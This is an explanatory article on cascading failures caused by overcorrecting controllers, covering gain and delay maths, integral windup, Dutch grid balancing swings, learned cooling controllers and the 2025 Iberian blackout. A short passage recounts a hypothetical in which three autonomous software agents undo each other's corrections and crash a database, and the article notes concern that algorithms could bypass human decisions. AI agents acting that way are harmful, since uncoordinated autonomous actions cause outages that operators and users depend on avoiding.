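# Cascading failure when a learned controller overcorrects for an outage

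## Controllers, faults and learned control

A controller is a device, program or person that measures a system and acts to bring it back to a target. Automatic controllers run much of the machinery behind electricity supply, cloud computing and industrial cooling. When a power line fails or a server stops responding, an automatic controller usually reacts before any person can, and most of the time the reaction works. Occasionally, the controller overcorrects for a small outage and does more damage than the original fault. The correction turns a shortage into an excess, which causes further failures in equipment that the outage had not affected.

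The best-documented cases involve human operators and conventional automation. Some operators now fit controllers to data instead of writing them as rules, which changes what anyone can know in advance about how a controller will respond to a fault.

### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, an action changes the system, a sensor measures the change, and the measurement sets the next action. A thermostat in a cold room works this way. If the target is 20 °C and the sensor measures 17 °C, the error, which is the gap between target and measurement, is 3 degrees. The thermostat opens the radiator valve, the room warms, and the thermostat uses the sensor's next reading to adjust the valve again.

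Gain is the size of the correction a controller makes for a given error. If a valve opens by 10 per cent for each degree of error, a three-degree error opens it by 30 per cent. With twice the gain, it opens by 60 per cent. Delay is the time between an action and when its effect shows in the measurements. A heavy radiator may need twenty minutes to warm the air around the sensor, and until then the thermostat still receives a cold reading.

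In a cloud service, the controller in this loop is an autoscaler, which adds or removes servers as measured load changes. Suppose the target is 60 per cent processor use and ten servers are running at 90 per cent. A common rule multiplies the number of servers by the ratio of measurement to target, so the autoscaler launches five more, for a total of fifteen. The ratio expresses the error, and the gain is how strongly the rule responds to it. A rule that added ten servers instead of five at the same ratio would have twice the gain. The delay is the time a new server takes to start, load its software and begin handling requests, which can be several minutes. If the autoscaler measures again during that time and does not count the five servers already starting, it launches more.

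Overshoot occurs when a correction pushes a system past its target and into the opposite error. For example, a cold room becomes too hot, or an overloaded service ends up with idle servers.

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each one loads or disturbs other parts until they fail too. For instance, when one power line disconnects, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overheat and disconnect.

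An overshoot can start a cascade if it is large enough to knock out equipment. Otherwise the system may simply recover, as an overheated room cools down again. Suppose a power grid loses a power station and automatic switches disconnect customers to balance supply and demand. If they disconnect too many, the grid has surplus generation, its frequency rises, and other generators may shut down to prevent damage.

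### Rules, trained policies and repair agents

When a controller follows a written rule, an engineer has decided in advance how it responds to each measurement, and anyone who has the rule can work out that response before a fault occurs. Some rules are thresholds. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives two examples from power grids: an alarm that sounds when temperature passes a set limit, and backup power that starts when voltage drops. Other rules are formulas. The most familiar is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines as reacting to current, accumulated and changing errors. A PID-controlled heating valve opens when the room is cold, opens further if the room stays cold for an hour, and starts to close as the temperature rises.

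A learned controller is one whose responses engineers have fitted to data or simulated experience instead of writing them as rules. One way to produce it is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that raise a numerical reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, a function that maps the system's state to an action.

*Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes how Meta trained a policy to control airflow for data centre cooling. Most of Meta's data centres at the time drew in outside air and blew it through the server halls. The existing logic calculated an airflow setpoint, which determines how fast the fans run, from a few inputs such as server load, the temperature of the aisle that supplies air to the servers, and the pressure difference between that aisle and the hot aisle behind them.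 The learned policy chooses the same setpoint from many more readings. Its state is the sensor data on outside air, supply air and both aisles, plus the power the servers draw. Its action is a new airflow setpoint, and its reward measures how efficiently the plant uses energy or water.

Training takes place in a simulator based on the building's physics. The training program starts from a state in the historical records and tries many possible actions, and the simulator predicts the next state and the reward for each. The program then collects the pairs of state and action that earned the best rewards and adjusts the policy, typically a deep neural network, to fit them. The reward is used only in training, not in operation. The simulator can produce only the weather, loads and equipment faults that its builders modeled, so Meta overstates its range in saying that it allows training on "all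 possible scenarios", including conditions absent from the records.

Some learned controllers reach an action by prediction and search instead. Rawat describes one called BCOOLER, which a research team ran in 2022 on the cooling plants of two commercial buildings. A group of neural networks, trained on logs of past operation, predicts how much energy each possible action will use and what the sensors will read afterwards. Every five minutes the controller samples a large set of actions and keeps only those that satisfy

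μ + ασ ≤ u

for each sensor reading with a limit. Here μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the amount by which they disagree, u is the limit, and α sets how much caution the disagreement calls for. From the remaining actions the controller usually takes the one with the lowest predicted energy use. If none remains, control returns to the plant's written rules. The margin works only as well as the predictions do: if every network is wrong in the same way, σ stays small and an unsafe action passes.

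BCOOLER is a learned controller that chooses setpoints for the plant's conventional controllers, which drive the pumps and compressors to track them. Meta's policy likewise chooses a target for the fans. This arrangement limits what a learned controller can get wrong, but a bad target can still do harm when a conventional controller tracks it accurately.

A repair agent is a language-model program that diagnoses faults in running software from alerts, logs and measurements, which it reads as text. If it has the permissions, it can also restart a service, revert a software release or change a setting. Like a thermostat, it is a controller because it measures, acts and measures again. But it can issue any command that its permissions allow, while Meta's policy can produce only a setpoint. It also has no gain that an engineer could look up, because the size of the correction depends on which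 command the model chooses.

### Where learned controllers run infrastructure

The same learned controller can be given very different amounts of authority. It can advise a person who decides and acts, act once a person has approved, or act alone while people watch and are able to switch it off.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that began in 2016 by sending cooling recommendations to staff at Google's data centres. Staff found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked whether the same savings were possible without the manual work. By 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system chose the combination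 with the lowest predicted energy use that met its safety constraints, and the local control system checked the instructions before carrying them out. Operators could leave AI control at any time and return to the site's written rules. Over nine months, the reported efficiency gain grew from 12 to around 30 per cent.

Sources disagree about what to call this system. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described it as reinforcement learning. Rawat does not count Google's cooling as a confirmed case without a public primary source showing that it uses reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. The boundary between the two is blurred, since *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, presents a Google system for regulating temperature and airflow on a data-centre floor as an application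 of reinforcement learning. All of these are learned controllers in the sense used here. The 2018 post covers only the first months of autonomous operation, so it does not show how Google cools its buildings in 2026.

In 2021 Meta started a pilot at one data-centre region in which the policy acted alone, controlling the airflow setpoint directly. Meta reports that fan energy fell by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average, and that temperatures stayed within specification. By August 2026 the company had scaled the approach to its air-cooled data centres, according to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). Meta does not say there whether the policy acts alone at all of those sites. Most of its newest AI data centres use liquid cooling, which the announced rollout does not cover.

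*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites another production case, with energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent from a policy that a different research team trained on recorded data and deployed in a working data centre.

Vendors claim more than this, with less evidence. FLUIX AI (2026) announced that TenHats, a data-centre operator, had contracted to keep FLUIX's software in "continuous autonomous control" of cooling. The same press release describes the product as "human-in-the-loop", which is hard to reconcile with autonomous control. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists CoreWeave, Nvidia, AirTrunk and others as companies that have deployed its agents. The list does not show which equipment the agents control or whether staff approve their actions. The deployments may be real and extensive, but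 these accounts come from the companies selling the products.

The Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported energy savings are not always comparable and may offer little indication of what an operator could achieve at its own facility. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) examined 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 had validated their method only in simulation, while five had reached physical hardware or a production facility. These counts are approximate because the review worked from abstracts and classified each paper only once. More fundamentally, energy savings measure performance in ordinary operation, and a controller can save energy for years without meeting the kind of outage in which it might overcorrect.

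An autoscaler normally acts without human approval, whether its rule is written or learned, because approving every added server would defeat its purpose. It is less clear how many commercial autoscalers use learned rules, and the review by Ullah and colleagues does not settle this. They report that deep reinforcement learning has largely replaced hand-written methods in research on a related problem, assigning work to machines. Almost all of the evaluation replays recorded workloads from a few public computer clusters in simulation. They do cite a production system at a very large operator that uses day-ahead forecasts and hourly capacity limits to postpone flexible jobs until cleaner electricity is available, but that system plans ahead rather than correcting faults.

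Learned systems on power grids mostly advise operators. ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning can give its operators "real-time insights and recommendations". Dalrymple, who directs a programme on provably safe AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, says that people in control rooms now run the grid with support from pre-programmed rules. He treats learned control of the grid as a proposal that should wait for mathematical guarantees.

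American projects from 2026 are intended to assist human operators. The Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, as Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the department's laboratories, is working with Amazon Web Services to test tools for grid operators. A PNNL researcher says the aim is to augment human oversight, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

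RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators have already started to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault goes beyond monitoring because it means disconnecting the damaged section. It is unclear from this statement whether software disconnects the section by itself or a person confirms the step first.

The argument for giving learned controllers more authority on the grid is their speed. PNNL's *AI Ups Response Time when the Grid Goes Down* (2019) describes a 2011 blackout in the American Southwest that affected about 2.7 million customers within 11 minutes. Operators facing such an event look through a notebook or spreadsheet for the prepared scenario closest to what is happening and apply it. The laboratory's team used reinforcement learning to train an emergency controller that produced a countermeasure in milliseconds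 in a test environment. They offered it as decision support, but requiring a person to read and approve each countermeasure loses much of that speed.

So far the industry's stated position is to keep people involved. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, call for interfaces that let people check what the software proposes and stay engaged. Marc Spieler, a senior manager at the chip maker Nvidia, told Utility Dive that humans will remain in the loop "for now". The Utility Dive article also reports a concern that algorithms could bypass human decisions and cause the reliability failures that utilities want them to prevent.

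## How a correction becomes larger than the fault

A human operator, a written rule and a learned policy can all overcorrect, and overshoot is calculated the same way for each. A correction overshoots when the error changes sign, and the size of the overshoot is the largest error past the target. If a service needs fifteen servers, has ten after a fault and ends up with eighteen, the overshoot is three.

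The controller may then remove the surplus gently, letting the system settle at the target. If it overcorrects again, the system oscillates around the target. The oscillation dies out if each swing is smaller than the last, but growing swings continue until a piece of equipment reaches a physical limit or disconnects.

Correcting in the wrong direction is a different failure from overshooting. An operator who closes a valve instead of opening it worsens the shortage from the start, and the supply never crosses its target. A smaller gain reduces an overshoot, but it only slows the damage from a correction in the wrong direction.

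### Gain and delay in one equation

One equation can produce all of these outcomes:

e[t+1] = e[t] − k·e[t−d]

Here e[t] is the error at step t, positive for a shortage and negative for a surplus. The gain is k, and the delay is d steps. If k = 0.8 and the controller measures a shortage of 10, it orders a correction of 8, which takes effect d steps later. If k is negative, the controller corrects in the wrong direction and the error grows without changing sign.

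The same equation turns up in the training of neural networks. When many computers train one network in parallel, some of them calculate their adjustments from a version of the network that is already out of date. Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, show that near a solution the average error then follows this equation, and they derive the exact limit on the gain. For a positive k, the error shrinks to zero only if

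k < 2·sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

with the angle in radians. The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step and 0.618 with a delay of two. For longer delays it is close to π/(2d + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the gain that the system can tolerate. At ten steps the limit is about 0.15.

We can find the limit by trying solutions of the form e[t] = zᵗ, where z may be complex. Substituting this into the equation gives zᵈ⁺¹ − zᵈ + k = 0. Every error shrinks if all the solutions for z have a magnitude below one. At the limit, the largest z has a magnitude of exactly one, and the error repeats the same swing forever. The angle of this z is π/(2d + 1), which gives the formula above and a full swing of 4d + 2 steps, or ten steps with a delay of two.

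The table shows the effect of a fault that leaves a lasting shortage of 10, with a delay of two steps and no error before the fault. Negative numbers are surpluses.

| Step | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.0 | −6.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | −5.0 | −14.0 |
| 6 | 2.4 | −7.5 | −15.6 |
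| 7 | 1.2 | −7.5 | −10.8 |
| 8 | 0.4 | −5.0 | 0.4 |
| 9 | −0.1 | −1.3 | 12.9 |
| 10 | −0.3 | 2.5 | 21.5 |
| 11 | −0.4 | 5.0 | 21.2 |
| 12 | −0.4 | 5.6 | 10.9 |

In the right-hand column, the controller measures the full shortage at steps 0, 1 and 2 because none of its corrections has had a visible effect yet. It orders a correction of 8 each time, for a total of 24 against a shortage of 10. The third correction arrives when the system already has a surplus of 6. The surplus peaks at 15.6, the next shortage reaches 21.5, and by step 15 there is a surplus of 32.0. An autoscaler makes the same mistake when it does not count the servers that are already starting.

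With k = 0.5, the first three corrections add up to 15, which is still too much, but the swings shrink from 7.5 to 5.6 and then to 4.1. With k = 0.2, the system overshoots by 0.4 and then settles, but it recovers more slowly. At step 4 the shortage is still 6, whereas with k = 0.5 it has reached zero.

*Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness*, a 2024 paper on the same training problem, treats the corrections as continuous instead of stepwise. The error then fades without oscillating if gain times delay is below 1/e, about 0.37. It oscillates but settles up to π/2, about 1.57, and diverges beyond that. The table's three columns, with products of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6, fit these ranges. Near the upper limit, the continuous version allows too high a gain for a controller that acts at intervals. With a delay of two, it allows a gain of 0.78, but the stepwise limit is 0.618. The paper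 recommends a step size inside the oscillating range, so a designer may reasonably accept some overshoot.

The limit has held in at least one system more complicated than the formula describes. Giladi and colleagues trained an image-recognition network until it settled, then introduced a delay and continued training with different step sizes. The largest step size at which the network stayed settled was inversely proportional to the delay, as the formula implies. When they let the delay vary at random, their calculations gave the same relation to the average delay. Neither result comes from a power grid or a cooling plant. The equation also lets corrections grow indefinitely, but physical equipment limits their size, and that limit changes the outcome.

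### When the outage changes the system

In the training problem, k is the step size multiplied by the steepness of the error curve around the solution. The engineer chooses only the step size. Infrastructure controllers are similar. An engineer sets how many megawatts a controller adds for a given fall in frequency, but the grid determines how far each megawatt moves the frequency. An outage can change the effect of each megawatt while the controller's settings stay the same.

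Suppose an engineer tunes a controller so that k = 0.4 on the intact grid with a delay of two steps, well below the limit of 0.618. A fault then splits the grid and leaves the controller connected to a part half the size of the original. Each megawatt now moves the frequency about twice as far, so k becomes 0.8 and the controller produces the growing oscillation shown in the table.

An outage can also lengthen the delay, for instance by slowing the network that carries the measurements. If the delay doubles from two steps to four, the limit drops to 0.35 and the original gain of 0.4 is too high. These numbers are illustrative, but a controller that has worked well for years can fail this way in its first serious outage, because normal operation tests the gain only on the normal system.

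### Error that accumulates at a limit

An actuator is the valve, fan or generator that carries out a correction. Every actuator has a limit; a valve, for example, cannot open beyond 100 per cent. PID controllers keep a running total of past error, which lets them remove small errors that would otherwise persist, but this total causes problems when the actuator reaches its limit.

Suppose a cooling plant loses a chiller, and the room stays 3 degrees above its target for 30 minutes with the chilled-water valve already fully open. If the controller raises its commanded valve opening by one percentage point per minute for each degree of error, the command rises by 90 points in that time, from 100 to 190 per cent, although the valve cannot open beyond 100.

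When the chiller restarts, the room cools to its target, but the valve stays fully open because the demand is still far above 100 per cent. The running total falls only while the room is too cold, so at 3 degrees below target the valve takes another 30 minutes or more to begin closing. Engineers call this integral windup. It can happen without a high gain or a long delay, and it gets worse the longer the outage lasts. The usual remedy is to stop adding to the total while the actuator is at its limit.

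A learned policy that chooses each action from current readings alone keeps no running total of past error, but BCOOLER and Meta's cooling policy both pass targets to conventional controllers. If the learned policy sets a target that a damaged plant cannot reach, the conventional controller could wind up. This is an inference from how the two layers connect, not a reported incident.

Memory can reduce stability even when no actuator is at its limit. Giladi and colleagues found that a training rule that carries part of each step into the next needs a smaller step size to stay stable under delay. A variant in which each computer kept its own record of past steps had the opposite effect, so the effect of memory depends on what the controller stores.

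### Measurements that misrepresent the fault

A controller acts on a measurement, which may not track the fault closely. A measurement that exaggerates the error has the same effect as a higher gain, and one that lags adds to the delay. A measurement can even move in the opposite direction from the fault. For example, an autoscaler often measures load by processor use. If a database fails, the servers in front of it may sit idle while they wait for answers. Their processor use falls, and the autoscaler removes servers from a service that is already impaired.

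Averages can hide an oscillation. In European electricity markets, grid operators must match supply and demand from moment to moment, but they charge companies for imbalances over 15-minute periods. A grid that is 600 MW short for half of a period and 600 MW over for the other half has an average imbalance of zero.

Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2026), in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, found this effect in simulations of the Belgian grid. As the battery fleet grew, the pattern of minute-by-minute imbalances shifted clearly, while the 15-minute averages barely changed. They call this mismatch a serious risk for the operator because the averages no longer reflect what the grid needs to remain stable.

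The official quality figures can also miss an error that swings quickly from one side of zero to the other. The *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, also uses 15-minute averages to judge how well each control area balances itself. ENTSO-E counts large one-minute errors separately, but only if they don't return close to zero within 15 minutes.

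### Several controllers answering one fault

When several controllers measure the same error and each corrects it, their gains add. Four controllers with k = 0.2 act like one with k = 0.8 and produce the growing oscillation in the right-hand column. Each would settle on its own with an overshoot of 0.4, so an engineer who tested them separately would find nothing wrong.

Something close to this has happened on the Dutch grid. TenneT, which runs the country's high-voltage network, can call on automatic reserves to correct an imbalance. It also invites other companies to help. As TenneT's *Electricity market* explains, it publishes imbalance prices, and companies can deliberately depart from their schedules when this supports the grid and earns them money. This is called passive balancing. TenneT's *Balance delta* describes the published signal, which covers the volumes and prices of the reserves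 in use.

In March 2025 the Dutch grid operators wrote to their regulator that units helping to balance the grid were becoming a problem. More and more units were reacting very quickly to the published imbalance, and the grid was flipping from surplus to shortage and back. The operators' letter, Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, proposes limiting how fast units may respond to this signal. On one morning the imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1 GW between 8:00 and 10:00. Measurements from four large grid users show them switching on and off rapidly in the same two hours, and the operators argue that weather is unlikely to explain such simultaneous switching.

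TenneT's reserves are another controller responding to the same fault. According to ENTSO-E, the computer that directs such reserves typically takes a measurement and sends automatic instructions every four to ten seconds. The power plants and batteries that receive those instructions take longer to respond. TenneT told an industry meeting in February 2025 that if the market reacts faster than the reserves can, the reserves lag behind events and the swings reinforce themselves.

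There is strong evidence that the swings occur, since the industry associations Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL accept that they do and put them at 1 to 1.5 GW within a few minutes. The evidence that they are growing is weaker. Netbeheer Nederland reports that the average gap between one-minute and 15-minute imbalances rose from about 40 MW to about 60 MW, but it compares November and December 2023 with July and August 2024. Summer brings more solar power, so some of the increase may be seasonal.

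It is also unclear who causes the swings. The associations object that nobody has established which companies contribute, and that it is hard to prove whether a particular unit was reacting to the signal or changing its output for another reason. However, *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*, a study held by TU Delft, attributes oscillations to home batteries suddenly and simultaneously using passive balancing. The operators' case depends on how fast the units respond, not on whether their controllers are learned or follow written rules.

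TenneT first tried increasing the delay. From 3 December 2024 it published the signal five minutes late, expecting companies to react less. In the equation above, a longer delay makes a given gain more dangerous, so this could help only if enough companies stopped responding for the combined gain to fall. By February TenneT saw some improvement, but the swings were still too large for it to manage well. Energie-Nederland asked whether publishing the imbalance in real time would let companies hold themselves back. TenneT agreed that it would in principle, but declined because companies could use the information to manipulate the market.

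The operators withdrew the proposed speed limit in January 2026 because of doubts about enforcement, according to Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026). The regulator could not see how they would check that a unit was responding to the signal. The operators promised a broader proposal later in the year.

None of this amounted to a cascade. The Dutch operators say the swings were large enough to affect the frequency of the European grid and could cause an emergency in extreme cases. But ENTSO-E reports that continental Europe met its frequency target in both 2024 and 2025. In 2025 the frequency was outside its normal range for 13,922 minutes, within the permitted 15,000.

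In their Belgian simulation, Bruninx and colleagues used 2023 market data and added batteries that respond to a price published every minute, with a delay of two minutes. Each battery charges at full power when the price is below one threshold, discharges at full power when it is above another, and otherwise does nothing. If the grid is 100 MW short and 400 MW of batteries discharge at once, the shortage becomes a surplus of 300 MW. The operator must then pay for reserves to remove the surplus.

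With 200 MW of batteries, the operator's balancing costs were about 12.5 per cent lower than at the start. Costs rose again as more were added, and from 450 MW they exceeded the starting level. The batteries were still profitable, so their owners had no financial reason to stop. A price formula that produced fewer extreme prices gave the lowest costs from 300 MW upwards, possibly because it triggered fewer batteries at once.

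The exact thresholds are uncertain because the simulation leaves out reserves shared with neighbouring countries, and its batteries don't account for their own effect on the price. Researchers have proposed reinforcement learning for trading in this market, though mostly for a single company. A learned controller that accounted for its own effect and for the reactions of others might dampen the swings, and Bruninx and colleagues suggest that operators reward that kind of control. Many copies of a policy trained as if it were alone could instead behave much like the simulated batteries.

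Controllers can also work against each other when they pursue different targets. Joe Vaccaro, a Cisco executive, describes a hypothetical case in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026). A database slows down, and one software agent doubles its capacity. A cost-cutting agent treats the new capacity as waste and starts consolidating the database, while a third agent sends more traffic through it. The database goes down within two minutes. One agent treats another's correction as an error to fix, so adding up their gains would not have revealed the danger. The three real outages that Vaccaro offers as precedents arose from interactions between conventional automated systems.

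## How an overshoot spreads through a power grid

The imbalance on the Dutch grid swung by a gigawatt, and no cascade followed. A swing starts a cascade only if it pushes a measured quantity past the limit at which equipment disconnects.

Protection relays guard power stations, lines and transformers. Each relay measures the voltage, current or frequency at one piece of equipment and opens a switch when the reading passes a set limit. This automatic disconnection, called a protection trip, saves the equipment from damage, but the relay can only disconnect the equipment or leave it connected. A voltage one kilovolt (kV) over the limit can therefore disconnect a whole power station, regardless of what the rest of the grid needs at that moment.

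### Cascade, common cause and coincidence

In a cascade, a measurement passes a limit and equipment trips, which disturbs the rest of the system enough to push another measurement past its limit. Suppose four solar plants are close together, and each trip raises the voltage at the others by 3 kV. When plant A trips, plant B trips too, because it was only 2 kV below its limit. The voltage at the remaining plants has now risen by 6 kV, so plant C, which started 5 kV below its limit, also trips. This brings the total rise at plant D to 9 kV, and it trips even though its margin of 8 kV was more than twice what it needed to survive any single trip. If plant B had started 4 kV below its limit, only plant A would have tripped.

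In a common-cause failure, one event directly pushes several pieces of equipment past their limits, as when a storm brings down three lines. In a coincidence, unrelated faults happen close together in time. The test for a cascade is whether the second failure would have happened without the first. Timing is weaker evidence, since a common cause can also disconnect equipment within the same second.

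Real events often combine cascades with common-cause failures, and the remedies differ. A fast correction between trips can stop a cascade, but it does little against a common-cause failure, where the equipment has to be set so that it does not all respond the same way.

### Voltage and reactive power

The blackout of 28 April 2025 left more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal without power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, describes it as the first European blackout caused by overvoltage. Voltage in a grid acts somewhat like pressure in water pipes, and operators control it mainly through reactive power.

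Reactive power is power that flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of lines and machines, without doing useful work. Its unit is the MVAr, the counterpart of the megawatt. Janusz Bialek of Imperial College London explains that capacitors produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and coils absorb it, which lowers the voltage (Bialek, in *Iberian blackout*). Most customers' equipment contains coils, so demand tends to pull the voltage down.

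A transmission line does both. The reactive power it adds to the grid is roughly

B·V² − X·I²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are constants of the line. The first term barely changes, but the second grows with the square of the current. A heavily loaded line therefore lowers the voltage and a lightly loaded one raises it.

Conventional power stations can continuously adjust how much reactive power they absorb. Grids also have shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power whenever they are connected, and in Spain operators switched these by hand. Spanish wind and solar plants mostly ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

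### Corrections that raised the voltage

At 12:03 the power, voltage and frequency of the Iberian grid began to swing 0.63 times a second, and the swings lasted about five minutes. Bialek attributes them to faulty controls at an unnamed solar plant. From 12:19 to 12:22 the Iberian grid swung more slowly, about 0.2 times a second, in the opposite direction to the grid in eastern Europe.

Spanish and French operators had an agreed procedure for damping such oscillations. They reconnected ten 400 kV lines to tie the swinging regions together more firmly, and cut exports to France to reduce the flow between the regions. Voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, so they switched off some shunt reactors to raise it.

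Each of these measures left the grid with more reactive power. A line with reactance X carrying current I absorbs X·I² of reactive power. Connecting an identical line in parallel halves the current in each, so each absorbs a quarter as much and the pair absorbs half of what the single line did. The pair also produces twice as much reactive power. Cutting exports meant reducing solar output in the south, which lowered the current on lines across Spain. A line whose current falls by 20 per cent absorbs 36 per cent less. The reactors stopped absorbing reactive power when operators switched them off.

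The side effect was known. *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions* (Goggin, 2025) quotes Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish transmission grid, as writing that the measures tended to raise the voltage but that damping the oscillation took priority. In the last five to ten minutes before the blackout, operators reconnected reactors to bring the voltage back down. They also asked two gas-fired power stations to start up, but the quicker one needed an hour and a half.

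By then, operators were switching equipment rapidly. The US Electric Power Research Institute's (EPRI) *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators switched off 17 reactors and connected five lines. Local transformers and customers' equipment take time to adjust to each change, so operators usually pause between actions to see the effect. This adjustment time is the feedback delay from the previous section, with people as the controller. EPRI adds that such rapid switching can outpace the software that checks whether the grid is still secure.

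### From the first trip to the collapse

By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage on the 400 kV grid was below 420 kV. The times below come mainly from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which describes the investigation's final report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW |
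| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar capacity trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar starts to trip in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, automatic load shedding starts and Iberia begins to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France trips and the grid collapses |

The first 500 MW was a reduction in output, not a trip. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a power factor of 0.98, it removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption. Small wind and solar units were disconnecting or reducing their output in the same minute. Rooftop panels account for part of this, and data from two inverter manufacturers link the disconnections to high voltage.

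The Granada transformer tripped when the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV, well below the Spanish limit of 435 kV, because its relay was measuring the voltage on the other side. A transformer steps voltage down by a ratio that its owner can adjust. If the ratio was chosen when the grid voltage was lower, the lower-voltage side ends up too high when the grid voltage rises. Red Eléctrica suspected that this had happened at Granada. Two other transformers had tripped for the same reason just after 11:00 without serious consequences, so the trip alone doesn't explain the cascade.

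What a trip does next depends on the margin elsewhere. For a relay that acts without delay, Albustami and Taha calculate

K = S·Q / (n·h)

Here Q is the reactive absorption lost in the trip, and S is the voltage rise on the 400 kV side of another plant's transformer for each MVAr lost. The transformer's ratio is n, and h is the margin left before that plant's relay trips. If K is 1 or more, the second plant trips as well. The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr. If S were 0.04 kV per MVAr, an illustrative value, losing that absorption would raise the voltage on the other plant's 400 kV side by 6.6 kV. With a ratio of 1.8, the plant's relay would measure a rise of about 3.7 kV and trip if it had less margin than that.

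Voltage control counteracts this loop by absorbing more reactive power when the voltage rises. The fastest electronic devices respond within a tenth of a second and the regulators of conventional generators in a few tenths, but automatic transformer adjustments typically wait 30 seconds or longer before each step. Manual switching was too slow to help in the last 38 seconds.

Each trip also lowered the current on the lines that had carried the plant's output, so those lines absorbed less reactive power. The next large trip came 19 seconds after the Granada trip, and another followed within about a second. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the investigation, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*.

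Losing so much generation left Iberia short of power, and the grid's frequency fell. Automatic load shedding then disconnected pumps and customers to restore the balance, which is the right response to a shortage. But these loads had been absorbing reactive power, and disconnecting them reduced the current on the lines again. The voltage rose further and more generators tripped, which worsened the shortage.

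The grid collapsed less than 90 seconds after the first small plants disconnected at 12:32, and about half a minute after the Granada trip. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

ENTSO-E's incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. Spain's voltage was above 1.1 times nominal for 16 seconds, according to the chapter of the final report that *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reprints. The earlier oscillations also met none of the scale's criteria.

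### How much of the blackout was overcorrection

The official findings only partly support the view that operators overcorrected and caused the blackout in two countries by damping an oscillation.

The reactor switching comes closest to an overshoot. Operators switched reactors off to raise low voltage, and the voltage later went too high. But ENTSO-E found that the voltage was still within its operating range after the damping measures, and that reconnecting reactors helped to stabilise it until 12:32. The final rise began after that, as renewable plants reduced their output.

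Reconnecting lines and reducing exports corrected an oscillation but disturbed the voltage as a side effect. Load shedding corrected the frequency and also disturbed the voltage. The quantity being corrected did not overshoot in either case, so an engineer who checked each feedback loop for excessive gain or delay would have missed the danger. Load shedding also began after Kaschnitz's point of no return, so it may have sped up the collapse but probably did not cause it.

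ENTSO-E names no single root cause. Its investigators found that several conventional power stations had failed to provide the reactive power that Spanish rules required and faced no financial penalty for it. About 58 per cent of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to switch in the rest. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, but some generators were required to stay connected only up to that voltage, which left no margin before they could disconnect.

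Plants that disconnected too early made this worse. Some had set their relays to trip below the required voltage, and some disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let the peak pass. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements.

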